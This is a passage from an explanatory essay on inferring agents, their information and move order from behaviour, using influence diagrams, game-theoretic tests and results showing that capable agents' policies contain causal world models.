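One of their results does let data count against a description of a system as a game. In a potential game, a single function tracks how any player's payoff changes when that player alone changes its action. If the players have weighted versions of such payoffs, their responses must satisfy two conditions. When two players affect each other, both effects must have the same sign. For any loop of players, multiplying the responses in one direction must also give the same number as multiplying them in the other. With three players, this means that

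B₁₂ × B₂₃ × B₃₁ = B₁₃ × B₃₂ × B₂₁

If the identified responses violate either of these conditions, the players are not in a potential game of this kind. Satisfying both conditions is much weaker evidence that there are any players at all. Three weights joined by springs also satisfy them, because the energy in the springs has the same mathematical role as the function that tracks the payoffs.

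## Inferring what a decision-maker observes and who moves first

A producer can respond to its rival's output on the same day only if it sees that output before choosing its own. Otherwise it has to rely on what the rival usually makes. An influence diagram shows this observation as an information edge from the rival's decision to the producer's, so finding out who moves first largely means finding information edges. These are harder to find than other arrows because a decision-maker may have no reason to act on what it observes.

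### A smell that leaves no trace

Suppose the mouse on the ice can smell the cheese before it chooses a direction, and the smell comes from the correct side 80% of the time. The diagram now needs a node C for the side the cheese is on and a node S for the side the smell comes from. The new arrows are C → S, C → U and the information edge S → D.

When the cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, a smell from the left is not enough to change the mouse's choice. The probability that the cheese is on the right and the smell is misleading is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that the cheese is on the left and the smell is accurate is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Given this smell, the cheese is therefore on the right with probability 0.18/0.26 = 0.69. When q = 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.12/0.44 = 0.27, so the mouse should go left.

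| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Same chance after a smell from the left | Best rule | Chance of getting cheese with the smell | Chance of getting cheese without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | Always go right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | Follow the smell | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | Follow the smell | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The gap between the last two columns is the value of information. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines it as the best expected utility with the information edge minus the best without it. In the first row it is zero, and a mouse that cannot smell would behave the same way as one that can. Planting a smell on the left for one episode would not distinguish the two mice either, because both would still go right. To tell them apart, the experimenter first has to move q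 closer to one half.

### Observations that can never matter

Some information edges cannot be detected under any conditions. If the mouse can see the cheese as well as smell it, the smell adds no information. An optimal mouse would then have no reason to use the smell, however the ice, the odds or the reliability of the smell changed.

An observation W is non-requisite for a decision D if, given D and everything else the agent observes at D, W is independent of every utility that D can affect. Researchers can check this from the graph's arrows alone, using a test called d-separation. They trace every path between W and those utilities, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known variable blocks a path unless two of the path's arrows point into it. If two arrows do point into a variable, the path is blocked there unless that variable, or something downstream of it, is known. If every path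 is blocked, W is independent of those utilities whatever the probabilities are.

If the mouse sees the cheese, knowing C blocks the path S ← C → U and knowing D blocks the path S → D → X → U, so the smell is non-requisite. If the mouse can't see the cheese, the first path is open and the smell may matter.

Shachter (1998), in *Bayes-Ball*, gives a fast algorithm for this check and applies it to somebody who designs an experiment, sees the result and then acts. The benefit of acting depends on the state of the world. If the person can observe the state before acting, they don't need the earlier evidence, the design or the result. Otherwise, all three may matter to the action.

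With several decisions, the researcher has to run the check more than once. Suppose a mouse smells the cheese and decides whether to leave a mark on the floor. Later it sees both the mark and the cheese, and chooses a direction. Because it can see the cheese, it doesn't need the mark, so the edge from the mark to the choice of direction is non-requisite. Until the researcher deletes that edge, the smell counts as requisite for the decision about the mark, because the mark could guide the later choice. After the deletion, the mark affects nothing, and the smell becomes non-requisite too.

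Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this repeated deletion in 2000 and proved that it never removes a valuable observation. van Merwijk and colleagues proved that if an edge from a chance node survives all the deletions, the observation is valuable under some probabilities and payoffs. An experimenter with complete control over the environment could therefore give an optimal agent a reason to use any such surviving edge, but never an edge that the procedure deletes.

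The result applies only to agents with sufficient recall, meaning that an agent's own decision rules do not depend on one another in a loop. For diagrams without this property, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves only that some of the conditions in a proposed criterion are necessary. The result also excludes an agent's observations of its own past decisions. A mouse that must make two matching moves can plan to go right both times, so it gains nothing by observing its first move, even though the criterion keeps the edge from that move to the second.

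Leaving out a non-requisite edge does not harm predictions of an optimal agent's behavior. However, a suboptimal mouse might follow the smell of the cheese even when it can see the cheese, and an experimenter who saw this would discover both the edge from smell to the mouse's decision and the mouse's mistake.

### Setting the signal and changing its reliability

At q = 0.6, a film shows the mouse always heading towards the smell. This doesn't prove that the mouse smells anything. If the device that releases the smell also clicks on the same side, a mouse that only hears the click would look the same on film. A clockwork mouse with a smell sensor wired to its steering would too.

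Two experiments separate them. In one, the experimenter releases the smell on the left in a single episode while the device clicks on the right. In the other, the experimenter lowers the smell's reliability from 80% to 55% in every episode, without changing the click's, and gives the mouse time to learn.

| Mouse | Smell and click on opposite sides, one episode | Smell less reliable, every episode |
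|---|---|---|
| Living, uses the smell | Follows the smell | Always goes right |
| Living, uses the click | Follows the click | Still follows the click |
| Clockwork, wired to the smell | Follows the smell | Still follows the smell |

The single-episode experiment detects the arrow from S to D. The other experiment shows whether the rule for using the smell depends on how reliable the smell is, which distinguishes the living mouse from the clockwork one. At 55% reliability, when the smell comes from the left, the cheese is still on the right with probability 0.27/0.49 = 0.55, so the living mouse does best to ignore the smell.

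An experimenter who confused the two kinds of intervention could easily miss the edge. They might release the smell on a random side in every episode, as is natural in a randomised trial. The smell would then be useless to the mouse, so a living mouse would learn to ignore it, and the experimenter might conclude that the mouse had no sense of smell. A better design is to make the smell worth following over many episodes and then set it by hand in just one.

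Signals can also matter only in combination. Shachter describes a contest in which the contestant wins a prize if two fair coins match. A contestant who sees one coin still has an even chance of winning, and has to see both to know the result. Now suppose each of two lights is red or green at random, and the cheese is on the right when they match and on the left when they differ. A mouse that sees both lights always goes to the cheese, but its direction has no correlation with either light alone. Randomising one light and averaging over the other would not reveal the dependence, so the experimenter has to hold one light fixed while changing the other.

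Kenton and colleagues do not need to find a situation in which the signal is useful, because they assume that an experimenter can impose any decision rule. If the rule uses every observation, all information edges, including the non-requisite ones, become ordinary causal arrows. The assumption is reasonable for a program whose inputs are listed in its code but harder to apply to a mouse. Training the mouse to follow a smell means rewarding it for doing so, which raises the value of the information, and rewiring its brain could give it an input it never had.

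Information edges can also affect how one agent's rule depends on another's. In the hiring game, the firm's best rule depends on which workers go to university, because the firm sees their education. Mishra and colleagues point out that hiding education from the firm removes this dependence. The firm would then do best to hire everybody, whatever the workers' rule. If a change in how workers choose leads the firm to change its hiring rule, that is evidence that the firm sees their education, or something that reflects it.

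### Recovering information from choices alone

Sometimes a researcher can't record or control the signal. If a mouse follows a smell that the researcher doesn't know about, its choices look random. *Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu, 2016) shows that this apparent randomness can reveal exactly how much the agent knows.

Suppose there is no ice, cheese is worth 1, and the mouse can either go right or take a sure reward worth t. At q = 0.6, the smell comes from the right 56% of the time, and the mouse then assigns probability 0.86 to the cheese being on the right. In the other 44% of episodes, it assigns probability 0.27. If t is below 0.27, the mouse always goes right. If t is between 0.27 and 0.86, it goes right 56% of the time, and if t is higher, it always takes the sure reward. By varying t, the experimenter can infer both beliefs and how often the mouse holds each one, even if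 the experimenter cannot detect the smell.

A mouse with no information would switch all at once at t = 0.6, while one that could see the cheese would go right in 60% of episodes for every t between 0 and 1. Lu calls such curves test functions and proves that one agent is better informed than another exactly when its test functions are more spread out, in a precise sense. Choices between pairs of options are enough to identify the whole distribution of an agent's beliefs, and its utility up to a change of units.

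The method assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that its tastes stay fixed and that its information doesn't depend on which options are available. A mouse whose appetite varied from day to day would also appear to choose at random, and an analyst using the method would mistake changes in its appetite for changes in its information. The method also requires data on every relevant choice, and Lu leaves partial data for later research.

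Even with complete data, the method recovers what the agent knows but not how it knows it. A mouse that uses the smell holds each belief as often as a mouse that uses the click, so the two mice have the same test functions. To draw the information edge from the right variable, the experimenter still has to separate the smell from the click.

### Predictions when the information is unknown

A researcher with less data can ask which behaviour would make sense under at least one assumption about what the agents know. *Robust Predictions in Games With Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) shows that, in a game, the outcomes that meet this test are exactly the Bayes correlated equilibria. An outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if a well-informed mediator could produce it by privately suggesting an action to each agent, and no agent would gain by ignoring the suggestion.

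The same reasoning limits how often the mouse can go left. Suppose a researcher knows that the mouse wants cheese and that q = 0.6, but not what the mouse observes. When the mouse goes left, the cheese must be on the left at least half the time, or the mouse would do better to go right. The cheese is on the left in only 40% of all episodes, so the mouse can go left in at most 80%. If a long film showed the mouse going left 90% of the time, nothing it might observe could explain its behavior.

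Many other films would fit a wide range of accounts. The mouse could head towards the cheese anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time, depending on how much it knew. Bergemann and Morris also calculate how much prior knowledge about the agents' information narrows the predictions, for a class of games with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed uncertainty.

Researchers don't always need to identify agents' information to predict their behaviour. In *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022) study how agents would behave in a different game if their information stayed the same. The agents' observed behaviour limits what they could have known, which limits what they could do in the new game. If there are finitely many states, players and actions, a finite list of linear inequalities describes every possible prediction, even though the agents could be informed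 in infinitely many ways.

A large airline that concentrates its flights at a hub airport has lower costs there and attracts more passengers. It might also know more about its competitors' prospects. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (Han, Kaido and Magnolfi, 2024) uses Bayes correlated equilibrium to test whether airlines' decisions to serve a route are consistent with the hub airline knowing the hidden influences on every competitor's profit, while each competitor knows only those on its own.

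The data cover 1,810 routes in the United States in the first quarter of 2019, which Han and colleagues sort into 16 types of market. They reject the claim in 2 types with a strict correction for multiple tests and in 7 with a less strict one. All the rejections are in large markets or markets where the hub airline has a strong presence. The claim could still be false in the other types, because the test may have too little data to detect a difference. The rejections also depend on the assumed form of the airlines' profits and on the assumption that the airlines play an equilibrium. Still, market records alone provide evidence here about what decision-makers know, without a full specification of each airline's information.

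### Leader and follower

Han and colleagues model entry as a simultaneous choice, so their test doesn't address which airline decides first. Suppose a route has room for only one of two airlines. If one airline decides first and the other sees its choice, the first enters and the second stays out. If they decide simultaneously, there are two equilibria in which one enters and the other stays out, and the airlines may have settled on either. A record in which the same airline always enters is therefore consistent with both sequential and simultaneous decisions.

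For a more exact example, suppose two firms choose how much to produce. Buyers pay P = 24 − Q per unit for a total output of Q, and each firm's cost is 6 per unit. Firm 2 sees firm 1's output, q₁, before choosing its own. Its most profitable output is (18 − q₁)/2. Firm 1 anticipates this response and expects a profit of q₁(18 − q₁)/2, which is highest at q₁ = 9. Firm 2 then produces 4.5.

Now suppose the firms choose simultaneously, and firm 1's cost is 1.5 per unit. Firm 1's best output is (22.5 − q₂)/2 and firm 2's is still (18 − q₁)/2. Outputs of 9 and 4.5 satisfy both formulas, so the records match. Firm 1 produces more because it moves first in one case and has lower costs in the other.

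| Change | Firm 1 moves first | Firms move simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 and 4.5 | 9 and 4.5 |
| Firm 1 has to produce 6 for one day, without notice | 6 and 6 | 6 and 4.5 |
| Firm 1 has to produce 6 every day | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Demand rises to P = 30 − Q and both firms know | 12 and 6 | 11 and 6.5 |

The one-day change tests most directly for the information edge from firm 1's output to firm 2's. In the simultaneous game, firm 2 doesn't see that firm 1 has produced less, so it has no reason to change its plans. If the restriction continues, firm 2 learns to expect an output of 6 and responds as a follower would, so an experimenter who waits for the market to settle can no longer use firm 2's response to tell the two games apart.

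The rise in demand also distinguishes the two games, and it might happen without an experimenter. For each unit the demand intercept rises, the leader adds half a unit of output and the follower a quarter, while simultaneous movers add a third each. As with market power, though, this conclusion depends on what the researcher assumes about costs. Suppose firm 1 moves simultaneously and its marginal cost starts at 6 and falls by 0.5 for each unit it makes. It then produces 9 units at the original demand and 12 at the higher one, the same as the leader.

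A change in the slope of demand can separate these two. If demand became P = 24 − 2Q, the leader would produce 4.5 and the firm with falling costs would produce 3.6. The one-day restriction works without any information about firm 1's costs, as long as firm 2 would want to change its output if it knew what had happened.

### An order that carries no information

Suppose that in the simultaneous game firm 1 sets its output at nine in the morning and firm 2 sets its own at five in the afternoon, without knowing what firm 1 chose. Firm 1 moves first by the clock, but neither firm's problem has changed. Firm 2 still has to choose a single output that can't depend on firm 1's, and firm 1 knows that its choice can't affect firm 2's.

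The usual alternative to an influence diagram is a game tree, in which each branch is a possible sequence of moves. A tree has to put one firm's choice before the other's. If firm 1's choice comes first, the tree shows that firm 2 can't see firm 1's output by grouping all the points at which firm 2 might be choosing into an information set. Firm 2 has to use the same rule at every point in the set. An equally good tree puts firm 2 first and gives firm 1 the information set.

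Hammond and colleagues establish equivalences between multi-agent influence diagrams and game trees. In the diagram for the two firms, no path leads from one decision to the other, so the same diagram corresponds to both trees, one for each order of moves. The firms have the same possible rules and payoffs in each tree, so their best responses and equilibria are also the same. In both trees, forcing one firm's output for a day leaves the other's unchanged. An observer could tell the two orders apart only by timing the decisions, and the order doesn't affect what the firms should do if they care only about these payoffs.

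Two decisions can have a definite order even without an information edge between them. For example, Bob never sees Alice poison the tree, but he sees that the tree is sick when he decides whether to call the doctor. Because her action affects something he observes, her decision must come first. An experimenter can identify this order by making the tree sick and checking whether Bob calls the doctor, then poisoning it and checking whether it becomes sick.

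The tree example also shows how a game tree can hide useful structure. Bob can't distinguish a tree that Alice poisoned from one that became sick naturally, so the game tree joins the two histories in one information set, and his choice can't be the start of a smaller game. The influence diagram shows that the cause of the sickness doesn't matter to him, so an analyst can solve his decision separately. Hammond and colleagues find that a diagram often has more of these self-contained subgames than the corresponding game tree, which speeds up the calculation of equilibria and excludes more threats that nobody would carry out.

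### Which choices backward induction can explain

When players do see earlier moves, the standard prediction comes from backward induction. The analyst works out what the last player would choose in each situation, then what the previous player would choose anticipating that choice, and so on back to the start. An observer who doesn't know the players' preferences can still test whether their behaviour fits this pattern.

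Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, assume that an observer knows the game tree and which player makes each decision. The observer can remove any of the possible outcomes and see which remaining outcome the players reach each time. One of their examples can be read as a story about market entry, in which a newcomer can stay out or enter, and the existing firm can respond to entry by fighting or sharing the market.

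| Outcomes available | Result |
|---|---|
| Fight, share | Fight |
| Stay out, fight | Stay out |
| Stay out, share | Share |
| Stay out, fight, share | Stay out |

If one person had made all these choices, they would prefer fighting to sharing, sharing to staying out, and staying out to fighting, which is a cycle. Two players could make the same choices without either having cyclic preferences. The existing firm would rather fight than share, and the newcomer would like to share but stays out because it expects a fight. These choices are therefore evidence of two decision-makers with different preferences.

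Ray and Zhou prove that backward induction can explain a set of results exactly when they meet three conditions:

1. No player's choices between pairs of outcomes form a cycle.
2. If play of the whole tree ends in a particular part of it, play of that part alone ends in the same outcome.
3. If a player could have taken another branch, the actual result also wins when the only alternative is the outcome to which the other branch would have led.

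The results would break the third condition if the newcomer had entered when the existing firm could only fight, but stayed out when that firm could either fight or share and would have fought. No preferences could then explain the results by backward induction on this tree.

The same results can count against other orders of play. Suppose one player first decides whether to share, and if that player doesn't share, another chooses between fighting and staying out. The second player would stay out, and the first would prefer sharing to that. The tree therefore predicts sharing when all three outcomes are available, contrary to the table. A tree that starts with the decision whether to fight also fails, because it predicts a fight. If each outcome can appear only once in the tree, the table identifies the order of play as well as the number of players.

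The data don't identify all the players' preferences. The existing firm never gets to choose between a fight and the newcomer staying out, so the observer can't learn which it prefers. Ray and Zhou note the general limit that choices can't reveal how a player ranks two outcomes if the player can't switch from one to the other by changing its own action. The method also needs a lot of data. With ten outcomes, the observer would have to see the result for each of the 1,013 sets of two or more outcomes.

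If the observer doesn't know the game tree, the test can't rule out any pattern of choices. In *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, Bossert and Sprumont (2013) prove that for every pattern of choices from a finite set of outcomes, there is a game tree and a set of players that explain it. In one of their examples, outcome 1 beats outcomes 2 and 3 in pairs, and 2 beats 3, yet 3 wins when all three are available.

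The tree that produces this pattern has five players. Ann ranks the outcomes 1, 3, 2 from best to worst and can pass the decision to Ben or Cara. Ben chooses between 1 and 2, and prefers 2. Cara ranks the outcomes 2, 3, 1 and can pass the decision to Dan, who prefers 3 to 1, or to Eve, who prefers 1 to 2. When all three outcomes are available, Ben chooses 2, Dan chooses 3 and Eve chooses 1. Cara therefore passes the decision to Dan, and Ann passes it to Cara to get 3 instead of 2. Without outcome 2, Ben has to choose 1, so Ann passes the decision to Ben and gets her favorite outcome.

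This works because the same outcome can appear at the end of several branches. In an earlier paper, Xu and Zhou allowed each outcome to appear only once and found that backward induction then limits the possible choices. An observer therefore needs to know something about the tree before choices can provide evidence about who moves when. Unrestricted utility functions create a similar problem, because any rule is a best response under some utility function.

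### Moving first and committing to a rule

Moving first means taking an action that others can see before they choose, while committing means fixing a decision rule before the others choose theirs. The two often go together, but Mishra and colleagues use an example by Letchford and Conitzer that helps to distinguish them. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

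| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the leader and follower choose simultaneously, top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader does better by playing bottom, because the follower responds with right and the leader gets 3.

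The leader can do better still by committing to a random rule. If it tosses a fair coin between top and bottom, the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, so it plays right and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The best rule is to play top two-thirds of the time, which makes the follower indifferent. If the follower then plays right, the leader gets 3.67 on average. This advantage depends on the follower knowing the rule but not the action. If the leader simply moved first, a follower who saw it play top would play left.

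In the mechanised graph, moving first requires an information edge from the leader's decision to the follower's. Commitment is a mechanism intervention that fixes the leader's decision rule before the follower chooses its own. It doesn't require an information edge, but the follower must know about it. If the leader secretly commits to bottom, the follower still plays left. Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff in this case as 2, but their payoff table gives 1 for bottom against left, so a secret commitment leaves the leader worse off than no commitment.

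A player can also benefit from commitment when it moves second. In the leader-follower market, suppose firm 2 could bind itself to produce 9 if firm 1 produced 4.5, and 18 otherwise. Firm 1 would then lose money at any other positive output, because the price would be below its cost of 6. Firm 1 would produce 4.5, and firm 2 would earn the leader's usual profit of 40.5. Without a binding commitment, firm 1 could ignore the threat and produce 9, because firm 2 would then do best to produce 4.5.

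Anyone who identifies decision-makers by whether they adapt can mistake a committed decision-maker for a fixed process. Suppose the leader has publicly committed to bottom, and its payoff from top against left then rises from 2 to 5. A leader that was still free to choose would switch to top, but the committed leader keeps playing bottom. If the experimenter had announced the higher payoff before the leader committed, the leader would have played top. To detect the decision-maker, the experimenter has to change the payoff early enough to affect what the leader commits to.

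## Whether the system adapts or the process that produced it

A thermostat is like the committed leader, except that its designers chose its rule. If the heater starts to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. If the designers had known about the change, they would have built a thermostat that switched the heater on when the room was warm. An experimenter who changes the heater after the thermostat is built will therefore see a fixed process, while one who tells the designers about the change before they build it will see a new rule.

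Kenton and colleagues accept that, by their definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. Once developers freeze the trained policy, it generally isn't an agent, because it no longer changes when its actions have different effects.

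### Why include the designers

A rock that fits a pipe and a thermostat that suits its heater are both fixed processes, but the rock fits by accident, while the thermostat suits the heater because its designers cared about the room's temperature. Only an experiment that affects the designers can reveal this difference. If customers start to prefer cooler rooms, the designers will choose a lower setting. But if the designers learn that every heater will run on a timer, whatever the thermostat signals, they no longer have a reason to respond to customers' preferences. The thermostat and its designers together therefore pass the two-part test for a terminal edge.

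Examining how a system was trained is also useful in practice, because it can explain the system's behaviour. Suppose a company trains a content recommender to get clicks and then freezes it. The frozen recommender doesn't adapt if users begin to react differently to what they see, so an experimenter who tests it alone finds no agent. But training favoured recommendations that led to clicks, including any that did so by changing users' opinions. Someone who ignored the training would miss why the recommender influences opinions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that finding goal-directed behaviour often requires including the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

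### The objection that this assesses the wrong thing

In a comment on the summary by Kenton and colleagues, Leventov objects that most people think of agents as physical systems. A thermostat plus the history of its design is a strange physical system because it is spread over years and several places.

Suppose one toymaker studied the ice and the cheese before setting a clockwork mouse to head right, and another chose the same direction by tossing a coin. The two toys are identical, but only the first counts as part of an agent. Nobody could discover this difference by experimenting on the toys or taking them apart. Nor does it help predict what either toy will do when the ice changes, since both will keep heading right.

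A training process can also select for one goal while the system it produces pursues another. For example, a robot mouse might be trained in a barn where the cheese always lies under a lamp. Retraining it with the cheese away from the lamp would produce a different policy, so the experimenter would correctly conclude that the training process selects for cheese. Without further training, however, the robot from the original barn might still head for the lamp when the cheese is elsewhere.

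Including the creation process also makes many things count as agents. When Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. Everitt compared the reflex to the thermostat, which inherits its agency from its designers, and suggested reserving the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. Everitt described these ideas as half-developed.

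Leaving a variable out of the model can move the label "decision" from the designer's blueprint to the product. In an example from Kenton and colleagues' paper, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correctness as the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision instead. This is harmless if the modeller remembers that somebody designed the thermometer, but it could mislead anyone who takes the label to mean that thermometers make choices.

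The two verdicts on the thermostat answer different questions. Experiments on the designers explain why its rule suits the heater, while those on the finished device predict what it will do if the heater changes. A safety assessment of a program already in use usually needs the prediction, though the explanation may suggest which changes to test.

### A frozen system that reads

Language models are harder to classify. After training, developers usually freeze a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Yet the model can still switch tools when it reads that one has stopped working. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt through evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They put language models in the last group, partly because people can teach the models through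 prompts.

Suppose a frozen language model steers a robot mouse on the ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Before each episode, the model reads a note giving the probability that the robot will keep its footing. It heads right if that probability is 75% and left if it is 25%, which is the best response in both cases. A modeller can draw this in two ways.

| How the modeller treats the note | Decision rule | Does the rule respond to the ice? | Verdict |
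|---|---|---|---|
| As an observation, with an information edge into D | Right if the note says 75%, left if it says 25% | No | Fixed process |
| As part of what sets the rule | Always right, or always left | Yes | Decision-maker |

The model computes a function f(k, s), where k is the note and s is whatever else the robot observes. In the first drawing, f is the decision rule and never changes. In the second, each note k has its own decision rule, π_k(s) = f(k, s), and the experimenter changes that rule by changing the ice and the note together. Both drawings predict the same behaviour in every experiment. Richens and Everitt use both descriptions, sometimes writing a separate policy for each change in the environment and sometimes a single policy that takes the change as an extra input.

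The robot's unchanging weights are not enough to make it a fixed process, because the same argument would apply to the living mouse. The mouse's next action depends on what happened in earlier episodes, and if the modeller treats all those episodes as inputs, the way the mouse learns from them may itself be a fixed rule. The bandit algorithm is a clearer case, because its code certainly stays the same. Kenton and colleagues get an arrow into its decision rule by leaving the earlier picks and rewards out of the graph. If a modeller drew them as inputs to the next pick, that arrow would disappear.

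The verdict therefore depends on which variables count as inputs and which as mechanisms. With repeated play, a reasonable convention is to count anything that varies between episodes as an input and anything that stays the same over many episodes as part of the mechanisms. A note that arrives once and applies for a month would then be part of the mechanism, while a new note every episode would be an observation, like a smell. A document that a model reads halfway through a long task does not clearly fit either category.

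Some systems can find out about a change for themselves and others have to be told, however the modeller draws them. If the experimenter makes the ice slippery without changing the note, the living mouse slips for a while and then turns left. A robot that reads only the note keeps heading right unless somebody tells it about the ice. A robot that also reads a record of its own earlier episodes might turn left too, without any change to its weights.

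### The lookup-table objection

A sceptic can doubt whether any experiment on adaptation proves much, because a long enough table of responses can match any finite set of interventions, just as a fixed rule can match any film. Suppose an experimenter plans to test a mouse under five combinations of ice and cheese. A toymaker who knows the plan could fit a clockwork mouse with gauges that measure p and q and a table with one entry for each combination, and the toy would pass every test. If the experimenter added the moving floor from the terminal-edge test, the toymaker would add another entry.

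The experimenter can make the tests much harder to pass with a stored table by choosing them at random after the toymaker has sealed the toy. Suppose the environment has ten variables with two values each, and the experimenter can leave each variable alone, fix it at either value or reverse it. That gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, and the table needs an entry for each. A system that worked out the best action from a causal model would need at most 40 probabilities if no variable had more than two parents. If the toymaker filled in the table by tossing coins, the toy would have about a one in a million chance of passing 20 tests with two possible answers each.

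This is a strong practical argument against small tables and tables that are correct by luck, but it does not rule out a patient toymaker who worked out a million correct entries.

### Recovering a causal model from a policy

Richens and Everitt's theorem gives the strongest reply to the sceptic, although they do not discuss lookup tables. They consider local interventions, which change a variable's value in a way that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing it or reversing it. They also allow lotteries between such interventions. For each resulting change in the environment, σ, the system has a policy π_σ that satisfies

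expected utility of π_σ ≥ expected utility of the best policy under σ − δ

The regret bound δ limits how far the system can fall short of the best policy. The observer must know the utility function and the system's policy under every σ, and the variables must include all common causes. The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment but the best policy depends on it.

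If δ = 0, the policies identify the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

The example of the mouse on the ice doesn't meet the last requirement, because the mouse's choice affects which square it reaches. Suppose instead that the floor is dry and the mouse bets on a side by heading there. Two cooks put out the cheese, Rosa on 60% of days and Hugh on the rest. Rosa puts it on the right 80% of the time, and Hugh does so 30% of the time. The experimenter knows none of these numbers and sees only which way the mouse goes.

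The experimenter sets up a lottery in which Rosa puts out the cheese with probability m, and otherwise the experimenter puts it on the left. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.8m. A mouse that knows the odds will start heading right when this reaches 0.5, at m = 0.625. Since the experimenter can see the value of m at which the mouse switches, they can calculate that Rosa puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

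For Hugh, the experimenter puts the cheese on the right whenever the lottery doesn't choose Hugh. The cheese is then on the left with probability 0.7m, so the mouse switches to the left at about m = 0.714, which shows that Hugh puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.3. Rosa's probability is 0.8, so there must be an arrow from the cook to the cheese. In a third lottery, between the normal routine and cheese on the left, the mouse switches at m = 0.833. The cheese is therefore normally on the right 60% of the time, and Rosa must work on (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 60% of days. The experimenter now has the whole causal model without having seen the cheese or the cooks' rota.

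A mouse that isn't quite optimal may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.05, the experimenter can conclude only that Rosa's probability is between 0.76 and 0.84. With δ = 0.01, the range is 0.79 to 0.81. This matches Richens and Everitt's general result about imperfect agents. The experimenter may also miss weak arrows. If the mouse's regret could be as high as 0.05, for example, the experimenter could not distinguish two cooks whose probabilities were 0.80 and 0.78.

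They also prove the converse, that a good approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. To make good decisions there and after many other known changes, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

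### What the theorem leaves open

The calculation with the cooks used only the mouse's choices. If a toymaker built a lookup table that gave the right answer for every lottery, an experimenter could recover Rosa's and Hugh's probabilities from it in the same way. The theorem therefore allows lookup tables, but it excludes any system, table or not, that copes with all these changes while its policy contains no information about how the environment works.

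That is still a substantial result, because somebody or something had to put the information there. But the toymaker could have done that by filling in the table from knowledge of the cooks. The theorem gives no way to tell this toy from a living mouse that worked out the answers for itself, so it doesn't settle the dispute about creation processes.

A real experimenter can also run only a finite number of tests. If they test m from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they learn that the mouse switches at some m between 0.6 and 0.7, and that Rosa's probability lies between 0.71 and 0.83. A table with eleven entries would pass the same tests. More tests would narrow the range, but a longer table could pass those too.

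The result also depends on knowing the utility, because with a different one the same switching points would imply different probabilities.

*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026), a summary of a doctoral project, describes work with Karthika Mohan that extends the theorem to decisions that affect the environment. In one example, a controller turns on a sprinkler, which wets the lawn, and the state of the lawn determines the controller's utility. The mouse on the ice has the same structure, so the extension removes an important restriction. Ceriscioli also wants to recover the causal beliefs of agents that perform badly, such as which parts of the environment they consider safe to interfere with. He counts anything that maps observations to actions and maximises expected utility as an agent, including image classifiers, so the project assumes the label that the sceptic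 wants justified.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and change the goal. The agent moves between a finite number of states, all of which it can observe and can reach from any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

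√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the ice, P = 0.75. If δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 for goals with 11 steps and 0.06 for goals with 101. Even for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.09 at 101 steps.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, suppose a robot mouse will try to go right 20 times from the middle square. It must first choose whether to aim for more than k arrivals on the right or for at most k. The best choice changes between k = 14 and k = 15, which shows that the robot succeeds in moving right about three times in four.

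If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices may reveal that one action is more likely to succeed than another, but they place no limits on any individual probability. The original mouse, which makes one choice per episode, is close to this case.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated their assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, for every goal length there were some goals at which their agents failed completely. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

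The result rules out a general-purpose agent whose policy contains no information about the effects of its actions. But Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. It also doesn't show that the agent would adapt to a new environment. An agent whose policy no longer changes could achieve thousands of different goals on the original ice and fail at most of them if the ice became slippery, because its policy would still contain a model of the old ice.

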